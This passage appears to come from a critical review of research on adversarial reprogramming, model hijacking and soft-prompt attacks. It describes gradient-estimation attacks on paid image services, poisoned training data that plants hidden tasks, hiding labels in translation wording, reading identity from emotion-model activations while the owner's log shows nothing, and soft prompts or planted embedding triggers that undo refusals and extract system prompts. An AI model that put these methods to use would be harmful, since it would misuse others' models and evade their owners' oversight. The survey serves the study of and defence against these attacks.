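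It is less clear how much the victim model's training contributed. The two papers tested this by reprogramming networks with random weights. An untrained vision transformer classified film reviews more accurately than any other reprogrammed image network. In the 2018 experiments, an untrained network of the design used for film reviews classified the sentiment of Arabic tweets with 84.3% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for the trained version. Neekhara and colleagues note that tasks of this kind depend mostly on spotting telling words, and a learned table of words or patches can do much of that. The order of the letters matters more in DNA, where ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 48.6% without training, although an untrained Inception V3 still reached 91.2%.

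### Without access to the weights

The 2020 team that repurposed two commercial image services, mentioned at the start, was Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*. An outsider cannot calculate the gradient of the loss, but can estimate it by experiment. The attacker sends the training pictures with the current program W and computes the loss L(W) from the scores that come back. Then the attacker changes the program slightly in a random direction U, sends the pictures again, and sees whether the loss has risen or fallen. Averaged over q random directions, the estimate is

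gradient ≈ (b/q) Σⱼ [(L(W + βUⱼ) − L(W)) / β] Uⱼ

where β is the size of the change and b a scaling constant. Every picture costs q + 1 queries each time the attacker uses it. A larger q gives a better estimate and a larger bill.

Tsai and colleagues also assigned several old labels to each new one and averaged their scores. For example, "tench", "goldfish" and "hammerhead" might together stand for autism. Their three tasks were medical: recognising autism from maps of correlated brain activity, grading diabetic damage in photographs of the retina, and telling apart seven kinds of skin lesion. They tested the method on their own ImageNet networks, which they treated as black boxes, and in most cases it came within about three percentage points of the white-box version.

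Tsai and colleagues then experimented on services that anyone could pay for. They used two Clarifai filters, one for nudity and one for objectionable content in general. They also used Microsoft's Custom Vision, which trains a model on a customer's uploads without revealing the model, to make a traffic-sign classifier that they then reprogrammed.

| Service (number of labels) | New task | Queries | Cost | Accuracy |
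|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai nudity filter (2) | Autism | 24,000 | $23.20 | 65.7% |
| Clarifai content filter (5) | Autism | 23,800 | $23.04 | 67.3% |
| Clarifai content filter (5) | Diabetic eye damage | 26,400 | $31.68 | 72.8% |
| Microsoft traffic signs (43) | Autism | 10,230 | $20.46 | 67.8% |

The Microsoft query counts show how little training was involved. With q = 10, training used 10,230 queries in total, which is a single pass over the 930 brain scans at 11 queries per scan. With q = 1, it used 1,860 queries and cost $3.72, but accuracy was 48%, no better than chance.

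These experiments showed that a stranger can reprogram a commercial service for the price of a meal. They are weaker evidence that the reprogrammed classifier is useful. The autism figures rest on 104 test cases, about half of them people with autism, so an accuracy of 67% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. For eye damage, a ResNet-50 that Tsai and colleagues trained from scratch scored 73.4%, slightly more than the reprogrammed Clarifai filter, though with twice as many training pictures. All the services returned scores as well as labels. Tsai and colleagues also made no effort to hide what they were doing, and sent a nudity filter thousands of pictures of brain correlations surrounded by coloured noise.

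### An ordinary way to adapt a model

Tsai and colleagues presented their method mainly as a way to do transfer learning, the reuse of a trained model for a new task, rather than as an attack. They were interested in fields such as medicine, where labelled examples are scarce and fine-tuning, the usual approach, can do badly. On an autism task, fine-tuned ImageNet networks scored about 53%, while the same networks with a black-box program scored 70%. The comparison somewhat favours reprogramming because the researchers ruled out data augmentation, the common practice of enlarging a small collection with altered copies. Specialised methods for autism had already reached 69%.

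Other researchers took up the idea and mostly dropped the word "adversarial". Englert and Lazić list medical images, molecular toxicity and time series among its uses, and *BioMedVR* (2026) continues the biomedical work. The method appeals to legitimate users because the model stays frozen, so one copy can serve many tasks, and because nobody has to share the weights.

How much labelled data this takes is the subject of Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, who analyse classifiers that return only a label. Take m inputs to the new task. Let R be the largest number of different label sequences that the permitted programs can draw from the classifier on m inputs, and T the largest number of ways in which the permitted output mappings can translate one of those sequences. Program and mapping together can then produce at most R × T different sets of answers.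 The fewer there are, the fewer examples it takes to pick a good one. If log R and log T grow no faster than d_R log m and d_T log m, apart from constants, the number of examples that guarantees a result within ε of the best achievable grows roughly as

(d_R + d_T) / ε²

Halving the permitted shortfall therefore takes about four times as many examples. Ye and colleagues distinguish the loss caused by too few examples from a loss that no amount of data can remove. An output mapping can merge old labels but cannot split one. If the wildlife charity's classifier labels both 3s and 8s "shark" under every available border, no mapping can distinguish them.

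Reprogrammed models are also vulnerable to small changes in their inputs. In *Endowing Visual Reprogramming with Adversarial Robustness*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reprogrammed three ordinary ImageNet networks to recognise traffic signs, then altered the test pictures slightly to provoke mistakes. The networks correctly classified between 0.03% and 1.5% of the altered pictures. Starting from networks hardened against such changes and including altered pictures in the training raised this to between 17% and 25%, still far too low for use in a car.

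The black-box method did not improve accuracy on a newer model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, tested it on satellite photographs of ten types of land, with 16 labelled examples of each. GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024, classified 59.4% correctly when asked directly. It classified 59.1% correctly with Tsai and colleagues' method, which cost $72, and 60.1% with a later refinement, which cost $101. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the newer model is less sensitive to small changes in its input, so the random directions give little information about how to improve the program. Tsai and colleagues' method still reached 68.1% on Clarifai, where it had first worked, for $48.

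Their alternative sends the service each of the 160 training pictures once, unaltered. They trained the last layer of their own network to imitate the answers, then learned a program for that network using exact gradients, which they could compute because they had its weights. This scored 87.2% with GPT-4o as the service and 83.2% with Clarifai, at a cost of 30 and 20 cents respectively. The method is a great improvement for people with little data, but it hardly qualifies as covert repurposing, because the service's owner would receive only 160 ordinary satellite photographs and the service does none of the later work.

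Zhang and colleagues also tested their local network without help from a service. In a version of the experiment that used CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, as the service, the local network reached 80.1% with only a learned frame and a retrained last layer. Imitating the service first raised the result to 85.7%. Reprogramming the service directly by Tsai and colleagues' method gave 77.3%, so a user with the 160 labelled pictures and a downloaded network did better without the service than by reprogramming it directly.

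### Exploiting a bias the classifier already has

The most recent attack uses image transformations instead of a dense learned pattern. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) observe that a classifier trained for one purpose often also responds to other properties of its inputs. A filter for indecent images, for instance, may react differently to light and dark skin. The attacker only needs a transformation that enlarges this difference until it determines the label. Cerreta and Costa's tool divides the picture into rectangles and changes the brightness, colour, compression or geometry of each. It improves the transformations with a genetic search, which repeatedly selects the candidates that best separate the two groups, then combines and mutates them.

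The researchers first made a digit classifier distinguish handwritten As from Bs with 96% accuracy, using "4" to stand for A and "8" for B. Their main target was an image filter from the company FalconsAI that labels pictures "normal" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). With the best transformation, these two labels separated faces that a public data set marks as black or white with 86% accuracy. Two other runs of the same search reached 73% and 84%. Accuracy was 64% to 66% for separating men from women and about the same for separating people up to 25 from those over 25, where guessing would give 50%. Letting three transformations vote raised accuracy to 87% for race, 69% for gender and 68% for age.

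Shifting, blurring, recompressing or brightening the transformed pictures lowered performance by at most 2.1 points, presumably because this kind of transformation changes whole regions and does not depend on exact pixel values. The owner's log contains only the labels "normal" and "nsfw", so in principle it is as uninformative as in the earlier attacks. But an owner who checked would find that the classifier had labelled about half of a large batch of plain portraits "nsfw".

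Cerreta and Costa describe their attack as the first of its kind to need no access to training data or weights, but Tsai and colleagues had met that condition six years earlier, as had the black-box half of Neekhara and colleagues' work on text. The new attack does need the filter's probabilities, 7,000 labelled faces and, for each transformation, up to 26 million queries. The search took about five hours on a desktop computer, or some 1,400 queries a second, which is plausible for a model on the attacker's own machine. At Clarifai's 2020 price of roughly a dollar per thousand, the queries would cost about $25,000. Cerreta and Costa accept that limits on each account's queries would make the attack much more expensive. The search also uses maps of the pixels that most affect the filter's output, and the method the paper cites for making these maps normally calculates gradients through the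 network. An outsider would have to approximate that step or prepare the attack on a surrogate model they control.

The evidence also doesn't quite establish that bias makes the attack work. In 12 runs on black and white faces, every transformation mapped the white faces to "nsfw", which suggests a fixed tendency in the filter. Cerreta and Costa propose using their tool to look for such tendencies. But they also say that the digit classifier has no demographic bias, and the attack worked better on that classifier. If "bias" means any regular difference in how a model responds to two groups of inputs, every reprogramming attack exploits bias.

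### When borrowing the computation is worthwhile

In 2018 Neekhara and colleagues noted that all these attacks are pointless if the attacker could do the same job by training a cheap classifier. They trained a one-layer network about as simple as their replacement table. It did much worse than the reprogrammed victims, scoring 72% on surnames against their 99.7%. This is a fair test of whether the victim contributes anything, but it understates the attacker's alternatives, because full-sized text networks were also inexpensive to train.

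The next table shows the best white-box result for each task. The first three rows come from the 2018 work on text, the two DNA rows from Neekhara and colleagues' work with image networks, and the last three from Tsai and colleagues. The alternative is the best other method each paper reports, usually a network trained from scratch or fine-tuned.

| New task | Labelled training examples | Reprogrammed | Best alternative |
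|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of surnames | 3,632 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Type of question | 4,361 | 97.6% | 98.3% |
| Mood of Arabic tweets | 1,600 | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| Gene boundaries in DNA | 2,700 | 95.3% | 93.3% |
| DNA that wraps around a protein | 13,468 | 82.6% | 86.8% |
| Autism from brain scans | about 930 | 73.0% | 69.4% |
| Diabetic eye damage | 3,000 | 80.5% | 81.4% |
| Skin lesions | 7,800 | 82.1% | 78.7% |

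The alternative wins five of the eight comparisons and reprogramming wins three, all by no more than about four points. Every row also required labelled data, and anyone who has labelled data can train a model. The reprogrammed column assumes access to the weights as well, and an attacker with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware. The exception is a service that runs a publicly available network, because an attacker could prepare the program on the public copy and then use the service for the routine computation.

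The attacker mainly saves that daily work, and the saving is small for models of this size. For a text of 500 words, Neekhara and colleagues measured 7.9 milliseconds of processor time to assemble the coloured squares and 161.5 milliseconds to run one of their own text networks. Over a million texts, the attacker saves about 43 hours on one machine. A million queries at Clarifai's 2020 price would cost around $1,000, far more than renting a machine for two days. The theft therefore saves money only if the queries are free or somebody else pays for them.

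The captcha solver that Elsayed and colleagues imagined would meet that condition if the photo service were free. None of these papers tests captchas, although reading ten digits is a similar task. Elsayed and colleagues also saw a danger that people would use a model for tasks its provider forbids. Such a rule stops only people who need the provider's model. It would matter a great deal for a model with abilities that no downloadable model has, but the classifiers in these experiments have none.

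Sorting faces by ethnicity is the clearest case here of a task that a provider might forbid, but an attacker with 7,000 labelled faces could train a classifier for it without using anyone's filter. Cerreta and Costa see an advantage in using the filter because its owner would get the blame. Blaming the owner is hard to do while keeping the attack secret, because the log contains only the labels "normal" and "nsfw". To accuse the owner of sorting people by ethnicity, the attacker would have to reveal the transformation and the output mapping, both of which the attacker created.

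## Experiments that hide a second task in a model or read one from its outputs

All the attacks in the previous section alter the queries, which leaves evidence in any inputs the owner keeps. Adversarial reprogramming is especially exposed to detection because every query contains the same program. Salem, Backes and Zhang note in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* that an owner who discovers the program can easily block it. An attacker can avoid a shared pattern by planting the hijacking task during training. An attacker can also leave the model and its inputs unchanged and read a second task from numbers the model already computes.

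### Planting a task through the training data

Salem and colleagues assume an attacker who can add examples to the training data but knows nothing about the model. An attacker could do this wherever a model's owner collects data from many parties, as in federated learning, where several participants train one model together. They measure the attack's success by the hijacked model's accuracy on the hijacking task and by its accuracy on the original task compared with a clean model's.

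The crudest version adds handwritten digits to a collection of photographs and labels every 0 "airplane", every 1 "automobile" and so on. An owner who looked through the data would notice the digits. Salem and colleagues therefore train a separate network, the Camouflager, which combines a digit x_h with an ordinary photograph x_o into a new picture x_c. Its training minimises

‖x_c − x_o‖ + ‖F(x_c) − F(x_h)‖

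where F stands for the features that a public image network computes. The first term makes the new picture look like the photograph, and the second keeps its features close to those of the digit. The attacker puts the camouflaged pictures into the training data, and later passes every query through the same Camouflager.

A classifier for CIFAR-10's photographs was trained with 40,000 camouflaged digits added to its data. It classified camouflaged digits with 99% accuracy and photographs with 89.2%, half a point below a clean model. It classified plain digits no better than chance, so an owner who tested it on some would not discover the second task. Sorting celebrity faces into eight classes by make-up, smile and open mouth was harder to hide, because faces and CIFAR-10's photographs have similar features. The researchers added a loss term that pushes the features of the camouflaged images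 away from those of the original task's images. Accuracy on faces then reached 73.7%, and accuracy on the original task fell by 3.8 points.

The attack needs a large share of the training data. For digits, 10,000 camouflaged pictures were enough, which was 17% of the total. For faces, reducing the share from 44% to 28% lowered accuracy from 73.7% to 63.2%. The camouflaged pictures also contain visible artefacts, and anyone who compared them with their labels would find about nine in ten mislabelled. This is because the Camouflager pairs digits with photographs at random, but the label follows the digit, so a picture that looks like a truck may be labelled "bird". Salem and colleagues measured stealth by the numerical distance between camouflaged and real pictures and did not ask people to inspect them.

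### Hiding a label in the wording of a text

A language model's output is harder to use as a secret code because it also has to read like normal text. In *Two-in-One*, Si, Backes and colleagues (2023) solved this problem for translation and summarisation with an attack called Ditto. A sentence has many acceptable translations, so the choice among them can carry a message.

In one experiment by Si and colleagues, the victim model translated English into German, and the hijacking task was to decide whether an English film review was positive or negative. They divided 232 German stopwords (very common words such as articles and prepositions) into a positive and a negative set. They translated each review with Google Translate, then used a language model to substitute or insert words from the set that matched the review's label, while trying to preserve the meaning. They added the reviews and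 their altered translations to the victim's training data. After training, the attacker submits an unmodified review and counts the stopwords from each set in the translation, giving rare ones more weight. The set with the higher score determines the label.

The table compares hijacked models with BART, a language model that Si and colleagues trained openly for each hidden task.

| Original task | Hidden task (classes) | Hijacked model | BART |
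|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Mood of film reviews (2) | 84.6% | 94.4% |
| Translation | Mood of tweets (3) | 55.3% | 69.1% |
| Translation | Topic of news stories (4) | 93.3% | 95.1% |
| Translation | Whether a sentence answers a question (2) | 82.3% | 92.0% |
| Summarisation | Mood of long film reviews (2) | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Continuing a text | Mood of film reviews (2) | 67.5% | 94.4% |

The hijacked translators did their original job about as well as a clean one. They scored between 28.2 and 29.0 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, while the clean model scored 28.5. The altered examples for the film-review task made up about 1.4% of the training data. (The paper prints 0.0139%, which is the correct fraction with a percent sign added by mistake.) With a tenth as many altered examples, accuracy on the hidden task was only 53%, barely better than a coin toss.

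The evidence that the outputs look normal is weaker. Si and colleagues edited each translation in five rounds, which changed 55% of its words. One round changed only 25%, but the hidden task again reached only 53%. A summary they altered for training contains the phrase "whom becomes an slave". They measured stealth by comparing the hijacked model's translations of film reviews with Google's, and it scored 28.3, almost the same as a clean model's 28.4. But the added examples had also trained the hijacked model to translate film reviews, and after one round of editing it scored 41.9. The extra stopwords from the later rounds therefore lowered the score by about 14 points, a drop that doesn't show up in the comparison with a clean model. A monitor reading the translations might notice clumsy grammar, but would have no reason to suspect a sentiment classifier. An automatic filter for odd wording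 that Si and colleagues tried caught 77% of the altered sentences but also flagged 51% of the ordinary ones.

### When the attacker trains the model or supplies all the data

In the attacks on image classifiers, each hidden class needs an original label to stand for it, so the hidden task cannot have more classes than the original one. Salem and colleagues tried to get around this limit by sending each query twice, with a coloured square added the second time, but accuracy fell below 30%. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAMH*, removed the limit by letting the attacker run the whole training process, as an outside contractor or as someone who uploads finished models to a public library.

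During training, the attacker attaches an extra layer that converts the model's logits into scores for the hidden classes. The attacker removes this layer before delivering the model and keeps it. The attacker can then query the deployed model and privately apply the layer to the logits it returns. Neekhara and colleagues had used the same principle to get 14 categories from three of ImageNet's labels.

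He and colleagues report the two measures as ratios. The hijacked models kept at least 97% of a clean model's accuracy on the original task. Success on the hidden task varied more. A ResNet-18 that sorted photographs of house numbers into ten labels could also recognise 43 kinds of traffic sign, with 85% of the accuracy of a network trained only on signs. For a classifier of handwritten digits, also with ten labels, the figure was 64%.

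It is not clear how much the additional layer contributes. He and colleagues tested this only on a pair of ten-class tasks. Training the network on both tasks at once, without the layer or the noise that the attacker normally adds to each query, gave a ratio of 92%, and using both raised it to 95%. The attack also doesn't disguise the queries, so an owner who looked at a log of the digit classifier's inputs would see traffic signs covered in coloured noise.

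*Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack through a published dataset instead. Dataset distillation compresses a large collection into a small number of synthetic images that train a network nearly as well. The researchers blend the two tasks with a loss like the Camouflager's, cut out the most realistic-looking patches and join four of them into each synthetic image. They then adjust the images so that training on them changes a network's weights much as training on the full blended collection would. The attacker publishes the resulting dataset and waits for someone to train a model on it.

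With 50 images per class, the hijacked networks reached over 96% accuracy on hidden tasks with ten classes and over 64% on those with 100. The attack also worked when the victim used a different network design from the one used to prepare the images. On the original task, the hijacked networks' accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points of that of a network trained on a clean distilled set.

That is a low standard, because distilled images train a much weaker classifier. The hijacked networks classified only 64% to 68% of CIFAR-10's photographs correctly, compared with nearly 90% for the clean model that Salem and colleagues trained on the full collection. The attack needs few samples, but the attacker has to supply all of them. Adding real photographs made little difference to either task until they made up more than about 70% of the data. Above that share, accuracy on the original task rose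 and accuracy on the hidden task fell sharply. A victim who wanted a good classifier would therefore have a reason to add enough real photographs to weaken the attack.

### Reading a task that nobody planted

A network can compute more about its input than it needs to predict the labels it was trained on. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a small network to tell men from women in photographs of 500 people. They then trained a second network to name the person from the numbers in the first network's last hidden layer. It was right 33.7% of the time, while always naming the most common person would have scored 1.4%. They could also use the numbers produced by another gender classifier to tell four races apart, and this worked about as well when the classifier had been trained on faces of only one race as when it had been trained on all four.

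SnatchML, the attack by Ghorbel and colleagues, does this without training a second network. The attacker needs at least one labelled reference picture for each class of the new task, such as one photograph of each person to be identified. The attacker runs the reference pictures through the victim model and stores the logits or activations for each. For a new picture x, the attacker collects the same numbers, written z(x), and finds the nearest reference:

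answer(x) = the label of the reference xᵢ for which the distance between z(xᵢ) and z(x) is smallest

In this invented example, an emotion model returns three logits for each face:

| Picture | Happy | Sad | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, Anna | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Reference, Ben | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| New picture | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The model labels all three faces "happy". But the new picture's scores are closer to Anna's (a distance of 0.24) than to Ben's (1.30), so the attacker concludes that the picture shows Anna.

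The example also shows why the number of new classes has no fixed limit. Three labels can distinguish at most three people, but three continuous scores define a space that can hold any number of reference points. These points do become more crowded as people are added. When Ghorbel and colleagues used digit classifiers to recognise between 4 and 40 faces, accuracy fell as the number of people grew relative to the number of digits, though it still exceeded 80% for some combinations with five times as many people as digits.

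Their main experiments used models trained to recognise emotions in CK+, a collection of short video clips of posed expressions. The attack tried to identify 85 people who also appeared in the training data, but in different images. With a small convolutional network and a ResNet-9, it ranked the right person first about 40% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance. With the same two models, it was right over 60% of the time on the Olivetti collection, which has 40 people who were not in the training data, compared with 2.5% by chance. It did worse with MobileNet and a vision transformer, where the right person was among the five nearest matches on CK+ at most 30% of the time. The 40% and 60% results are the highest that the paper gives for emotion models on these two collections, and a later table gives the small convolutional network 33% on CK+ and 56% on Olivetti.

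The attack also worked on medical data. A ResNet-9 trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays separated viral from bacterial cases with 76% to 78% accuracy, and a heart-rhythm classifier picked the right person out of 90 about 30% of the time. The attack was weaker at inferring sex or ethnicity from models trained on other attributes of a face. It was right 53% to 63% of the time for sex and 27% to 42% of the time for ethnicity. Ghorbel and colleagues compare the ethnicity results with 20% for random guessing among five groups, but Song and Shmatikov used the same collection of faces and found that always guessing the largest group is right 42.5% of the time. Unless Ghorbel and colleagues balanced their test pictures, their attack did no better than that at inferring ethnicity.

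### How much the model contributes

Ghorbel and colleagues offer two explanations. One is spare capacity: a network with more weights than its task needs may learn additional things, such as the shape of a face or whether somebody wears glasses. The other is that a network acts partly as a random projection, which means that it scrambles its input but roughly preserves which inputs are close together. They cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. If A is a suitable random linear map into k dimensions, then with high probability every pair u, v among N points satisfies

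(1 − ε)‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖Au − Av‖ ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖

provided k is at least of the order of log N / ε². The number of pixels does not matter. Ghorbel and colleagues acknowledge that the lemma does not strictly apply to neural networks, which are not linear, but they point to related results for networks with random weights.

To test the role of spare capacity, they varied the networks' width from 0.25 to 2.5 times normal. Wider networks often identified people better, by up to about 13% for the small convolutional network, although some hardly improved. This does not separate the two explanations, because a wider network also produces more numbers per picture, and a random projection into more dimensions preserves distances better.

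Their other results favour the random projection. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet identified 65% of the people in CK+ and 91% of those in Olivetti, more than any of the emotion models. The small convolutional network with random weights identified 67% of the people in CK+ from its activations and 47% from its logits. The columns of that table are headed "Trained on CK+", but the caption and the discussion describe an untrained network. If the test conditions were the same, training the network on emotions made it worse at telling people apart.

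The gap between activations and logits also fits, because networks with few logits lose a lot of accuracy when the attacker can read only the logits. For handwritten digits, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with ten logits fell from 91% to 62%, while that of the ResNet-18 with 1,000 logits fell only from 93% to 91%. Ghorbel and colleagues attribute MobileNet's resistance to its small size, but a MobileNet trained on ImageNet identified 76% of the people in the Olivetti dataset, while the one trained to recognize emotions identified less than 8% in their table on compression.

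If the network mainly preserves distances, an attacker might do as well by comparing the original pictures pixel by pixel, without any model. Ghorbel and colleagues compare SnatchML with chance, with adversarial reprogramming and with models trained openly on both tasks, but not with pixel comparison. That method could do well on their data, because Olivetti's portraits have a uniform background and two frames from the same CK+ clip differ mainly in the expression. Nearly every model scored close to 100% on a set of nine celebrities whose different expressions were made by an image generator from neutral photographs. The experiments therefore show that identity can be read from the numbers an emotion model produces, but not that the model makes identification easier.

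Song and Shmatikov give more direct evidence that a network's original training can help with a new task. They also reused a trained network's early layers for a new task, with a small set of labelled examples, and report that this can work better than training a network from scratch on the same examples.

### Two remedies and their cost

Ghorbel and colleagues' first remedy, meta-unlearning, trains the model on its original task while adjusting the weights to make it worse at the hijacking task. The developer must therefore know in advance which misuse to prevent. The table shows the results for emotion models and identifying people in CK+. In the stronger "trained attacker" attack, the attacker has enough labelled data to train a network on the hijacking task.

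| Model | Emotion accuracy, before → after | SnatchML | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 94% → 67% | 29% → 33% | 84% → 12% |
| ResNet-9 | 95% → 62% | 21% → 27% | 41% → 11% |
| MobileNet | 93% → 77% | 24% → 23% | 65% → 50% |

Meta-unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on its original task by 16 to 33 points and did not weaken SnatchML. It worked much better against the trained attacker. If a network with random weights can already distinguish people, removing learned identity information is unlikely to stop SnatchML, which only measures distances.

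Song and Shmatikov had similar trouble with censoring, which trains a network to keep a chosen attribute out of its inner layers. One method lowered identification by their gender classifier only from 33.7% to 30.2%. Another lowered it to 10.6%, but an extra step by the attacker raised it to 16.4%.

The second remedy, compression, replaces the model with a narrower version, which lowered accuracy on the original task by less than three points. It is a partial defence against outsiders who see only logits, but a poor one against an owner who can read everything. With a ResNet-9 at a tenth of its normal width, an attacker could identify 14% of the people in Olivetti from the logits, down from 23%, and 36% from the activations, down from 48%. On X-rays, the logits became almost useless for separating viral from bacterial pneumonia, with accuracy falling from 76% to 54%, but the activations still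 gave 76%. On CK+, an attacker could identify people from the activations as well as before.

### An approved model on approved inputs

The owner described at the start, who uses an approved emotion model on security cameras to identify people, does not need to plant anything in the model or alter a query. With SnatchML, a second program would copy the model's activations, compare them with those of a few hundred reference photographs and write a list of names on another computer. The model's log of emotions would be the same whether or not the second program was running. Comparing queries would not reveal the program either, because the model would receive the expected video at the usual rate.

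An output monitor therefore cannot detect this use from the log. An inspector would have to look outside the model for evidence such as stored activations, a collection of labelled faces, software that reads both, or staff who act on the names. Ghorbel and colleagues say the EU's AI Act ranks systems by the task a model was trained for, and argue that rules of this kind miss such misuse.

The owner in this example would not need SnatchML, because anyone who has the video can copy it and run ordinary face recognition. That would probably be more accurate and would also leave the emotion model's log unchanged. SnatchML's advantage is that the owner can truthfully tell an inspector that the approved model is the only one on the premises.

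The information in a model's activations matters more when whoever reads them doesn't have the original pictures. Song and Shmatikov describe systems that split a model in two to protect privacy. A phone or camera runs the first layers and sends only the resulting activations to a company's servers, which run the rest. Their experiment with a gender classifier shows that the company may still be able to identify the person without the picture.

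## Experiments with soft prompts in language models

Some language model servers accept numbers in place of text, just as a company running the later layers of a split model receives numbers from a customer's phone instead of a picture. Anyone allowed to send these numbers to a language model can send a soft prompt. Researchers have used soft prompts to adapt frozen models to new tasks and to make models answer requests they normally refuse. They ran these models themselves, so their experiments don't show whether an outsider could do the same to someone else's model.

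### From text to embeddings

A tokenizer splits text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The language model uses that number to look up the token's embedding, a vector of d numbers, in a table. The layers that follow work only with these vectors, so the model can also process vectors that are not in the table, as vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* explains. A soft prompt can use any point in this d-dimensional space, whereas a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens supplies only 32,000 points.

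Let E(T) be the embeddings of an input text T, one row per token, and let P be a soft prompt of k rows, each with d numbers. The model receives the two stacked together, [P; E(T)]. Given N examples, each with a text Tᵢ and a wanted answer yᵢ, training looks for the P that minimises

L(P) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log Pr(yᵢ | [P; E(Tᵢ)])

As in the search for an adversarial program, the optimiser follows the gradient of this loss, but here it changes only the numbers in P. The gradient calculation runs back through all the layers, so whoever does the training needs access to the weights. The answers in the formula can be any text, including translations, category names, or replies that the developer trained the model not to give.

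*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) used soft prompts of 80 vectors. In models with 7 to 8 billion weights, each vector had 4,096 numbers, so each prompt had 80 × 4,096 = 327,680 numbers. For a model with 8 billion weights, this is one learned number for about every 24,000 weights. At two bytes per number, the prompt takes up two-thirds of a megabyte and the model 16 gigabytes.

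### Prompt tuning as a way to adapt a model

Soft prompts began as a way to save storage. Fine-tuning produces a complete copy of the model for each task, and each copy of the largest version of Google's T5 has 11 billion weights. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, kept one frozen copy and trained a separate soft prompt for each task. A five-vector prompt for that model has only 20,480 numbers, and a server can process requests with different prompts together.

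"The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning" tested prompts of 100 vectors on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks. On small models, the prompts did worse than fine-tuning, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and closed at 11 billion weights. At that size, even a single vector gave strong results. A T5 model with a soft prompt also beat GPT-3, which was over 220 times larger and received its instructions and examples as text. Both models are now long out of date.

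However, prompt tuning depended on how the frozen model had been trained. T5 had been trained to fill gaps marked by special symbols, and never on natural text without them, so Lester and colleagues first trained it to continue ordinary text. When they skipped this step, only two of the five model sizes worked well. On many tasks, some of the others never learned to give a permitted answer and scored 0%. Fine-tuning easily overrides the gap-filling behaviour, so these failures are consistent with the limits proved for prompt tuning.

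### Refusals and supposedly forgotten facts

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) used learned vectors to undo safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They tested four downloadable models with about 7 billion weights each: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard. Vectors trained separately for each request succeeded on at least 99.4% of requests on every model. Vectors trained on half of the requests also worked on nearly all of the other half. The attack needed less computing than fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals, and it succeeded at least as often.

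These rates are generous because they count a request as successful if any version of the vectors produced during training worked. For Llama 2, a stricter count gave 68.5% instead of 100%. The test for success was also crude. It only checked for stock refusal phrases, so it can count nonsense as a harmful answer, as Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also scored the replies with a toxicity classifier, and toxicity rose significantly for most of the models.

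Schwinn and colleagues' second experiment concerned unlearning, or training a model to forget something. They asked 55 questions about the Harry Potter books to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget them. In another test, they taught Llama 2 invented facts and then used standard methods to remove them. In both cases, learned vectors recovered significantly more of the missing information than plain questions did. This suggests that unlearning had partly hidden the knowledge without erasing it, although a measure that counts one correct answer among many attempts will also count some lucky guesses. Asking each question 100 times and letting the model vary its answers also worked well.

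The unlearning result matters for repurposing because a developer might remove knowledge from a model to limit what it can be used for. But in both experiments the attacker has downloaded the model and runs it privately, with no owner's log or monitor to evade, so the attack is not covert in the sense used here.

### A learned vector stored as an ordinary word

A soft prompt contains no words, so nobody can type one into a chat window. *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (Yang, Backes and colleagues, 2024) shows how an attacker who supplies the model can make a soft prompt usable through typed text. The attacker trains a vector, writes it into the model's embedding table as the entry for some token, and publishes the altered file. Anyone who then types that token feeds the learned vector to the model.

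Many people download models from such third parties. In March 2024, the official version of Llama 2 had 1.4 million downloads, and one user's compressed copy had nearly 250,000. An unofficial copy may need less memory or let users avoid waiting for the developer's permission.

One trigger made four models reply to any question with a fixed sentence, almost word for word. Another made them answer the question in the style of a pirate. A third made them answer requests they would normally refuse. For comparison, Yang and colleagues used an established method that learns a string of ordinary tokens instead of a vector, though limited memory forced them to run it at a reduced setting.

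| Model | Pirate-style answers, two test sets | Refused requests answered: learned vector | Refused requests answered: learned text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 98 and 97 of 100 | 96 of 100 | 51 of 100 |
| Vicuna-13B | 99 and 95 | 95 | 48 |
| Llama 2 | 98 and 99 | 60 | 21 |
| Mistral | 84 and 93 | 82 | 30 |

A fourth trigger made models repeat their system prompt, which developers often want to keep secret. Mistral reproduced 98 out of 100 exactly.

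Without the trigger, each altered model scored exactly the same as the original on a standard set of nine language tests, so an owner who checked the model's performance would find nothing wrong. The attack overwrites one row of the embedding table, which is set during training like the other weights, although Yang and colleagues describe the weights as unchanged. An owner with the original file could find the altered row by comparing the two tables, but someone who downloaded the altered copy to avoid applying for the original could not make that comparison.

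A filter that deletes odd-looking words removed 99% of the triggers when the trigger was a stray accented letter, but as few as 3% when it was an everyday expression. Everyday expressions have a disadvantage for the attacker, though, because ordinary users also type them. Those users would set off the hidden behaviour by accident, and some would probably report it.

### Why a soft prompt seldom works on another model

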